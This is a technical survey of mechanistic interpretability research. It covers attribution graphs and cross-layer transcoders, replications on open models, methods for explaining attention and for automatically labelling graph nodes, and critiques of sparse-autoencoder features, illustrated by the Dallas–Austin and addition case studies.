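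Dallas influences the logit in three ways. Its direct edge contributes 0.10, the path through the "Austin" node contributes 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075, and all paths through Texas together contribute 0.525 × 0.80 = 0.42. The total is 0.595, about six times the direct edge alone, and about 70% of it goes through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the real graph by changing features in Haiku itself. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations.

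| Group inhibited | Effect on other features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "Austin" features fell, capital-naming features barely changed | Other state capitals |
| "capital" | Capital-naming and "Austin" features fell, Texas features barely changed | – |
| Name a capital | – | Words that are not capitals |

In another experiment, the researchers took the California features that are active when the prompt mentions Oakland instead of Dallas. They activated these features on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain this. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, although some needed stronger activations.

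The changes in the answer are better evidence than the changes in other features, because the intervention method nearly guarantees some of the direct effects that the graph predicts. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Haiku can use the state as an intermediate step here, but they do not show how much of the model's usual confidence in "Austin" comes from that step and how much from the shortcut.

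### How much the features capture

The plain replacement model, without error nodes or frozen attention, is a harder test of the CLT because each layer works on the imperfect output of the layers before it, so mistakes build up. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. With it, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and including easier tokens would probably have raised the figure.

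| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

Haiku's cross-layer transcoder has three times as many features as the smaller model's, and more of them are active on each token, yet its error is almost twice as large. The published figure of 50% agreement is for the smaller model and may not apply to Haiku.

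Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. In the simplified Dallas graph, the error node has an influence of 0.525 × 0.20 = 0.105, so the replacement score is 0.895. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, weighted by the node's influence. It therefore gives partial credit to nodes that get only some of their input from error nodes.

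On the 18-layer model, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved these scores more than any other change. On one example prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, though completeness was nearly the same at 0.80 and 0.78. On another, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter paths explain part of the gap in replacement scores, because a path counts toward the score only if it avoids error nodes at every step.

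Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take more compute to train than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, but they need fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the same training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. The researchers expect per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, to produce useful graphs too.

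Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so pruning is unavoidable. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, while completeness falls by about 20%. The cost varies with the threshold, as these results for one prompt about an acronym show:

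| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to study, but raises the share of input it leaves unexplained from 13% to 30%. Even 55 nodes are too many to take in at once, so researchers usually combine similar features into supernodes before drawing a diagram like the one for Dallas.

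### Replications on open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers cannot check these results directly. In 2025, several groups rebuilt the method for open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind described this work in a joint report, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The work included a library called Circuit Tracer, which supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Anyone can also generate graphs on the website Neuronpedia, where users had made more than 7,000 by the time of the report.

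The replications produced generally sensible graphs, with some parts missing and others that nobody could interpret. The behaviours were often simpler than those in Haiku because the models were smaller. CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

The report also shows that improving a transcoder's training objective does not always make attribution graphs more complete. Adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders in GPT-2 reduced their reconstruction error but did not improve replacement scores. In another experiment, transcoders were trained to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning the graphs became slightly less complete.

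Pruning and the sparsity penalty both make a graph smaller, and the report found that combining them works best. It recommends training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where researchers had already traced a circuit by hand. Its CLT had 589,824 features, with about 79 active per token. The replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 small 59% of the time. A CLT of this size has about 3.4 billion parameters, more than 25 times as many as GPT-2 small.

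For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", many of the most influential features were relevant and easy to interpret. Several promote later years, and one is active just before larger numbers in dates, prices and measurements. The researchers also found an unexpected feature that promotes even years after an odd one. In ordinary text, it is most active before the second half of a contrast such as "pros and cons".

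The match with the hand-traced circuit was partial. The neurons in that circuit promote years after the one in the prompt, whichever year that is. One of the most influential CLT features instead promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the prompt. Another contributes only when the year in the prompt ends in 11, so it looks more like an entry in a lookup table than part of a general comparison. Goodfire chose all the features using a single prompt, and combining several prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. The CLT may also break one general mechanism into many special cases.

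Training a CLT has since become easier. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library with tools for training, automatic labelling and graphs, and a visual interface. They trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, using one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. On GPT-2 and the Llama model, their CLTs explained 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with replacement scores around 0.8 and completeness scores around 0.95. These scores are higher than those in Anthropic's examples for the 18-layer model, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison does not show that the newer CLTs are better.

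A TopK CLT normally allows the same number of active features in every layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) instead shares a total of 360 per token across all layers, so the number in each layer can vary. On 100 prompts, this raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. These gains are small, but they require no extra active features.

Per-layer transcoders remain the practical choice for larger open models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used existing ones for Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, but the only existing CLTs it used were for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers have also applied per-layer transcoders beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) builds them for image-generating diffusion models.

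### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows the information attention heads move between tokens, but it does not explain why they attend to one token rather than another, because the researchers fix the attention patterns before computing any edges. The Dallas graph, for instance, shows that information from "Dallas" reaches the end of the prompt, but it does not show why heads attend to "Dallas".

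Sometimes an attribution graph leaves out the part of the computation that explains the output. One prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features on the first "Sally" connect directly to the output, so a researcher can learn only that the model said "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. Induction heads attend to "Sally" because it comes after an earlier "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this match. In this case, the graph reveals less than earlier work on these heads did.

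Multiple-choice questions lead to the same problem. Haiku answers B when asked which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces this answer to features active on the tokens of option B, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, which is the only difficult part of the question.

Ameisen and colleagues report that this gap makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts, and they chose case studies where it matters less. The gap would also affect the indirect object identification task, because a graph with frozen attention would leave out how the S-inhibition heads steer the name mover heads.

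### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this choice. A head's attention score for two positions is the dot product of a query from one and a key from the other. Both are linear functions of the residual stream. If SAEs have already split the stream into features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

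score = Σ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, aⱼ and vⱼ are the same for a feature at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion to separate the fixed weight of each pair of features from their activations on a particular prompt.

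Suppose a feature for aunts is active at 2 on the second "Aunt", and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle is active at 3 on "Sally". If the head's weight for this pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A second pair, with activations of 1 and 2 and a weight of 0.4, adds 0.8. Most of the head's score for "Sally" would then come from the match between aunts.

Researchers also need to know which heads are responsible for each edge. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and a signal can pass through any head, or none, at each layer in between. With five layers of 12 heads each, there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible sequences, not counting different token positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. A signal can then pass through at most one head per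 edge, which makes each head's contribution easy to calculate.

However, this puts the MLP layers back between the features. Edges through them are no longer linear, so these graphs lose the main advantage of transcoders. Kamath and colleagues also tried using a transcoder-like replacement for attention or adding SAEs on attention outputs, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

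The new method at least partly supplied both missing explanations. On the first "Sally", some heads match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt", and copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". On the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues scaled down the features for such names, but only in their effect on these heads' attention scores. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

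For the question about World War II, the heads respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Suppressing these features on B while adding them to another option made Haiku choose that option instead. But the researchers could trace only part of how the model decides that 1945 is correct. The features seem to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, and the rest is hidden in error nodes.

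When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku uses one set of attention heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another that does so when they don't. The researchers had thought it might first recall the colour of a banana and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished a correct sum, 18 + 5 = 23, from an incorrect one.

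These explanations cover attention scores but not the attention weights that the softmax function computes from them. Each weight depends on the scores at all positions, so a score of 3.8 for "Sally" means little without the scores of the other words. The method can calculate those too, but someone still has to search them to find out why the head didn't attend elsewhere. Many pairs of features also contribute to a typical score, and a diagram usually includes only a few.

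SAEs can find the features that queries and keys use, but *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes a method that needs neither SAEs nor any training.

### Replacing attention as well

Another remedy is to replace attention layers in the way that transcoders replace MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a layer that imitates an attention block but has far more heads. Only a few heads are active at each token, and each can write only a single direction to the residual stream. In the original block, a head may do several jobs or share a job with other heads. Lorsa is meant to give each head a single job that people can identify.

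The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes these available for Qwen3-1.7B, with Lorsa heads as a separate kind of node. Neuronpedia has also published a version of the Dallas graph that includes Lorsa heads. These graphs can show which narrow head carried a piece of information from one token to another. But where a Lorsa head attends still depends on comparing queries with keys, and several heads can share the same comparison. Explaining why a head attends to a particular token therefore still requires something like the pairs of features that Kamath and colleagues use.

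Another option is to change the language model so that its attention is simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives GPT-2 further training that removes most of the connections between tokens. The sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution carried by attention. Draye and colleagues plan to add this approach to CLT-Forge. The drawback is that the resulting circuits belong to the retrained model, and the original may do the same task differently.

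## Labelling and grouping the nodes of a graph

Software can now compute attribution graphs much faster than people can read them. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* cites an estimate from Lindsey and colleagues that annotating a single graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. At that rate, one person working full-time would need roughly four to eight years to annotate the 7,000 graphs that users had made on Neuronpedia by 2025.

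Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so each useful result may take four to eight hours of work, or somewhat less if researchers give up early on unpromising graphs.

### What people do by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages on which it is most active, some on which it is weakly active, and a list of the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers tend to respond to one word or a few related words, so they are easy to name. Many features in late layers promote a particular token, and researchers label these "say Austin" or "say a capital". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and to name them a researcher may also need to look at the features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels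 written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

The researcher then groups features into supernodes. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues give their model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features promote the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one supernode.

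The supernodes need edges too. Suppose a Texas supernode has two features. The first gets 60% of its input from Dallas features and none from the other Texas feature. The second gets 20% from Dallas features and 50% from the first Texas feature. Ameisen and colleagues average the two Dallas shares, weighting each feature by how much of its input comes from outside the group:

(1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.47

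A feature that mostly repeats what others in its group have already computed therefore counts for less.

Ameisen and colleagues want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Otherwise, they group features by whatever similarity matters for their claim. Their Michael Jordan supernode, for instance, includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. They tried clustering features automatically by decoder direction and by connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They describe the process as somewhat subjective, and they left readers to judge whether the groups make sense rather than measuring their quality.

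Finally, the researcher chooses which paths to show. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features representing the fact that the prompt is a maths problem. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the remaining diagram explains. Their completeness scores therefore describe the pruned graph, which explains more than the diagram most readers see.

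### Clustering by attribution profile

ADAG automates the whole process after tracing. Its nodes are the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, though the method would also work with transcoder features. For each neuron and prompt, it computes an attribution profile made up of two lists of numbers. The first list shows how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second shows how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

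The text examples that activate a neuron most show where it is active, but the cause may be much earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only for neurons in the first three layers.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG measures how similar their input lists are (a) and how similar their output lists are (b), using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposites. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two as

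similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose both neurons respond to "Dallas" but affect the output differently, so that a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.5, but this formula gives 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, b is negative and the similarity is zero. ADAG averages these values over all the prompts on which both neurons appear. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as connections in a network and divides the network where they are weak. A person has to choose the number of clusters.

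Arora and colleagues ran this on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and set the number of clusters to 64. Almost no cluster contained neurons with entirely opposite effects on the output, whereas with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, 10% of the pairs of neurons within clusters had opposite effects. But the clusters overlapped a great deal. Their silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means a typical member is about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to its own.

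Language models then write labels for each cluster, and a second model tries to predict the cluster's profile from the label alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. For eight groups that people had already chosen for the Dallas prompt, automatic labels averaged 0.77 on inputs and 0.81 on outputs, while an expert's averaged 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison is biased towards the automatic labels, because the researchers kept the best-scoring of 20 attempts for each group.

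### Testing features on new prompts

Another approach is to test how features respond to prompts written for the purpose. According to *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, Birardi and Paulo have a language model write probe prompts related to the original prompt, then group features by their activations across the probe prompts.

For the Dallas prompt, the probes might be short sentences about Dallas, Texas and capital cities. A feature that is most active on "Texas" in every sentence that mentions the state belongs in a Texas group. One that activates on "is" whenever a capital's name comes next probably belongs with the features that promote capitals. Someone reading only passages from a fixed dataset could easily confuse the two features, since both may be active near place names.

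Probe prompts test a proposed label directly, but only for concepts that a person or language model has proposed. If the model under study takes an unexpected step, there may be no probe to reveal it.

### Giving the descriptions to a language model

In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) look for the simplest method that works. They build graphs for Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders and give all the annotation to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which:

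1. Reads five passages that activate each feature, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description.
2. Sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups.
3. Goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds each one to a group or leaves it out. It can also create a new group, but the instructions say this should be rare.
4. Reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

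GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. Its instructions are to separate features for a concept from features that promote the word for it, and to ignore punctuation and most grammar. Annotation costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model wrote a description of each supernode from the descriptions of its features. The researchers then used two tests. In feature detection, a language model had to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to the supernode. In text detection, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

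| Grouping | Features grouped | Supernodes | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | – | – | 10% | 50% |

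The automatic groups match the human ones on text detection and do much better on feature detection. Part of that lead probably comes from how the feature detection test is designed. Its wrong options are features that the annotator left ungrouped, and people grouped only about 34 features per graph. Some of the features they left out may also fit a group, which makes the right option harder to identify. GPT-5 mini also formed its groups from the same kind of description that the test uses, while people may have grouped features by their connections. Text detection is the better comparison, and on that test the two sets of groups seem about equally readable.

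The researchers next tested whether the method finds an expected intermediate step. They wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as that step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the right state or country on 97 of them. On two of the other three, it missed relevant features in the pruned graph, and on the last, the graph had none.

GPT-5 mini can recall that Dallas is in Texas, so it might be biased towards a Texas group before it processes any descriptions. Patel and colleagues therefore tested the groups by changing the features in Gemma. Setting the intermediate supernode to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling it raised the probability, whether or not Gemma had originally answered correctly. These results are good evidence that the groups contain features that affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the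 method could find a step nobody expected.

The method also makes little use of the graph. GPT-5 mini does not receive the connections between features, or each feature's layer and token position. It groups features by the meaning of their descriptions, so it could merge two features that have similar descriptions but different functions.

### A search through 1,000 graphs

Cheap annotation lets researchers look for interesting graphs without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off just before a word that Gemma predicted with at most 80% confidence, excluding common words like "the". GPT-5 mini annotated the graphs, and GPT-5.4, a stronger model, then rated each one on five criteria, including hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to read themselves,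 and found two of them interesting.

One of the two prompts was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". Several supernodes concern rivers, although the prompt does not mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler explanation may be that these features only help to predict "Fork", since "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river. The researchers report no interventions to test either explanation. The other prompt is about which Academy Award a film won, and in its graph separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other categories are active at once.

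The search shows that two language models can reduce 1,000 graphs to a set that people can read in a day or two. Annotation would have cost about $50, plus the cost of the ratings, while people would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours. But the yield of two in ten is weak evidence that the selection was good, because nobody read the other 990 graphs. GPT-5.4 may have rejected many interesting ones, and ten graphs picked at random might have done as well. The rating instructions also use Anthropic's published findings as examples, including the hidden Texas step, so the ratings may favour graphs that resemble those findings.

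### When the labels are wrong

For most features, nobody can check a label against every input that might activate the feature, but addition is an exception. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

The plots showed that the researchers had made many mistakes when labelling features from text alone. One feature is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. In the example passages, the next number always ended in 5, so they had taken it for a feature that represents any sum ending in 5, which would also be active for 7 + 8. The mistake changes the account of how the model works, because the first kind of feature is a step in the calculation and the second is its result. They also struggled to distinguish features that track a number's rough size at different scales. They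 expect labels to be even less reliable in areas like refusals, where there are many shades of meaning and no plot to check against.

Automatic labels for addition have a different fault, which is that they rarely describe the calculation. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 addition prompts, and only 12 of the 1,885 supernode names described a step in the addition. About 65% named something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% only indicated that the model was about to produce a number. Gemma's features may be part of the reason, since the account of addition that the researchers hoped to recover comes from other models.

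On 20 of these graphs, the supernodes still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A group called "plus sign" is easy to match to its members, but the name doesn't describe how the model adds. High detection scores therefore don't guarantee that an annotated graph explains anything.

ADAG's clusters for addition are more informative, probably because it compared neurons across all 10,000 problems rather than just a few passages of text. One cluster is labelled "sums near 42", but a plot of its activity shows that it also responds to sums near 140, so even this label is incomplete.

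ADAG's labels are also unstable. Arora and colleagues published two lists of names for the same clusters of neurons. One cluster is called "western state capitals" in the first list and "Montana capitals" in the second. Another is called "small state names" in one list and "Delaware Wyoming" in the other.

### Labels from weights and circuits

Some of these mistakes arise because example passages show when a feature is active but not why. *Circuit Insights* introduces two methods for investigating the cause.

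WeightLens labels a transcoder feature using the transcoder's fixed weights, without a dataset or a second language model. It multiplies the feature's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens whose scores stand out. It also finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens in their labels. Large weights can be accidental, so it then runs each token through the model and discards those that fail to activate the feature. The remaining tokens become the label.

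This works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. WeightLens found a label that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Its labels were generally clearer than ones based on examples, but they missed more of the inputs that activate a feature. Where WeightLens failed, labels based on examples tended to be poor as well.

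CircuitLens is for features that depend on context. It traces a feature's activation back through the attention heads to the earlier tokens that contributed most, and hides the rest of the passage. It then groups the passages by the earlier features and heads involved. A language model describes each group, then combines the descriptions.

One feature in the thirteenth layer of Gemma-2-2B is active on many unrelated people and things. When the researchers used CircuitLens to keep only the tokens that contributed to the feature's activation, they saw that the text had already mentioned each person or thing, or had introduced it with a word such as "the", "this" or "former". CircuitLens can also trace a feature's effects on later text. Another feature is active on "on" and certain verbs, which suggests little about its purpose, but it mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based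 on".

CircuitLens labels based on 24 million tokens of text were competitive with, and sometimes better than, example-based labels drawn from 2.3 billion. The method still needs a language model to write the descriptions, and tracing effects on later text is slow because each new token requires a forward and a backward pass.

### Readable groups with little effect

*Circuit Insights* also scored each label by whether changing the feature moved the model's output in the direction the label implies. These scores were low for every method, including the older ones. The researchers think this is because other features do similar work, so changing just one has little effect.

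Changing a whole group does not always help. Arora and colleagues set each of ADAG's clusters to zero on the Dallas prompt, where Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| Cluster set to zero | Most likely answer | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | 96.5% |
| Capital city first token | Texas | 0.2% or less |
| Dallas Texas | Austin | 52.7% |
| Capital city initiation | Austin | 87.9% |
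| Iowa Cedar Rapids | Austin | 96.1% |
| Hawaii Hilo | Austin | 96.5% |

The first two clusters behave as their names suggest. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster, for example, raises the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. But 22 of the 25 clusters tested on this prompt changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points. The clusters for Iowa and Hawaii have clear names and appear in the circuit, but they have little effect on Llama's answer to a question about Texas.

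For the sum 18 + 24, Llama's answer stayed the same when the researchers set any one cluster to zero or doubled it. The clusters may still matter, because models add by several parallel routes, and one may be enough when another fails. To test this, researchers would have to ablate clusters in combination, and even 25 clusters form 300 pairs.

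## Whether learned features are the right units

The plan to build circuits from learned features depends on the claim that people can interpret features but not neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) set out the theory behind it in *From superposition to sparse codes*. Starting from the superposition hypothesis, they argue that sparse coding can recover the overlapping concepts if the concepts add together and only a few are present at a time. This follows from compressed sensing, the theory of rebuilding a long signal from a few measurements.

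In one older experiment on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, people looked at the words with the highest values on a coordinate and tried to spot an intruder among them. They succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary coordinates and 71% of the time after sparse coding.

Such comparisons are weak evidence about neurons. Rotating all the word vectors together would leave the distances between them unchanged, so a concept need not correspond to any one coordinate. Rotating a layer's neurons, however, would change what the layer computes, because each neuron has its own nonlinear function. This makes it more likely that a model's concepts line up with its neurons, but only experiments can show how far they do.

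### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary uses several features for a concept that a smaller one represents with a single feature. For example, a small SAE might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Neither dictionary is wrong, but the number of nodes in a circuit depends on the size of the dictionary.

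Absorption does more damage because it leaves a feature inactive on some of the inputs it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may be inactive on an S word such as "short", because the dictionary has a feature for "short" that already includes the S direction.

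The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose p is the direction for starting with S and c is the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, and the activation at "short" is p + c. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along (p + c)/√2 would reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower, and the S feature stays at zero on "short".

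An attribution graph for "short" would then lack the "starts with S" node that would appear in the graph for "sun". A researcher could easily conclude that the model spells the two words differently.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduce feature absorption by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first few thousand features, for example, must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on. The smallest dictionary has no room for a "short" feature, so its "starts with S" feature has to be active on "short" too. The researchers found less absorption in Gemma-2-2B, but reconstruction was slightly worse. Researchers still have to choose the dictionary sizes, which affect which concepts get a general feature.

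### Different seeds and untrained models

If an SAE finds a model's own units, training it twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features. ReLU SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

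Two dictionaries with low overlap can both be useful, since two SAEs can divide the same concept in different places and still describe the activations well. But a circuit found with one dictionary may have no exact counterpart in the other. To support a claim about the model rather than about one dictionary, a researcher should check that the circuit's main groups of features reappear with another seed.

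Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

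Random networks can produce readable features because text already has structure. "Dallas" has the same embedding each time it appears, so a feature can respond to "Dallas" even if the network does nothing useful with the word. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is part of the model's computation.

Interventions are better evidence, because a random network has no correct answers to disrupt, but Méloux and colleagues list causal analyses among the methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. For a circuit, one such test is to run the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights and see how much worse the result is.

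### Numbers on a circle

A dictionary also assumes that each concept has its own direction, but some concepts seem to be organised differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that several mid-sized models represent increasing numbers as successive points along a helix.

Suppose a model places the last digit of a number on a circle, with 36 degrees between neighbouring digits. Then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or the digit 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. Adding angles gives the correct last digit for every pair.

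A transcoder tends to cut the circle into pieces, with one feature for numbers ending in 6 and another for numbers ending in 7. The graph does not show that the two are neighbours. A single rotation may therefore appear as a table of up to 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits. The attribution graphs for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku contain features like this, including one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Haiku may use a lookup table, or the transcoder may have broken up a rotation, and the graph looks much the same either way.

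Replacing features with neurons would not resolve this. Arora and colleagues found ten neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, one for each possible last digit of a sum. Each neuron's attribution scores separated sums ending in its digit from other sums. A list of these neurons does not show a circle any more than a list of ten features does, because the shape can be found only by studying the units together.

### Circuits made of neurons

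Marks and colleagues had found that feature circuits for subject-verb agreement were much smaller than circuits of what they called neurons. But most of those neurons were coordinates of vectors such as the MLP's output. The MLP produces this output, m, by multiplying the list of its neurons' values, h, by a matrix W, the down projection:

m = Wh

Each coordinate of m is therefore a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, over 14,000 of them in Llama 3.1 8B.

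Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on this model with neurons (the entries of h) as the units. For each type of sentence, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it, setting every unit outside the circuit to its average. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, this difference between neurons and SAE features disappeared, and about 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each token, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

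The SAE circuits could include error nodes, so the SAEs' reconstruction error did not bias the comparison against them. Neurons need no error nodes, because together they reproduce the MLP's output exactly. Results on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were similar.

The figure of 200 leaves out much of the computation, though, including how information moves between words, because the attention heads kept working normally. The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read in a diagram.

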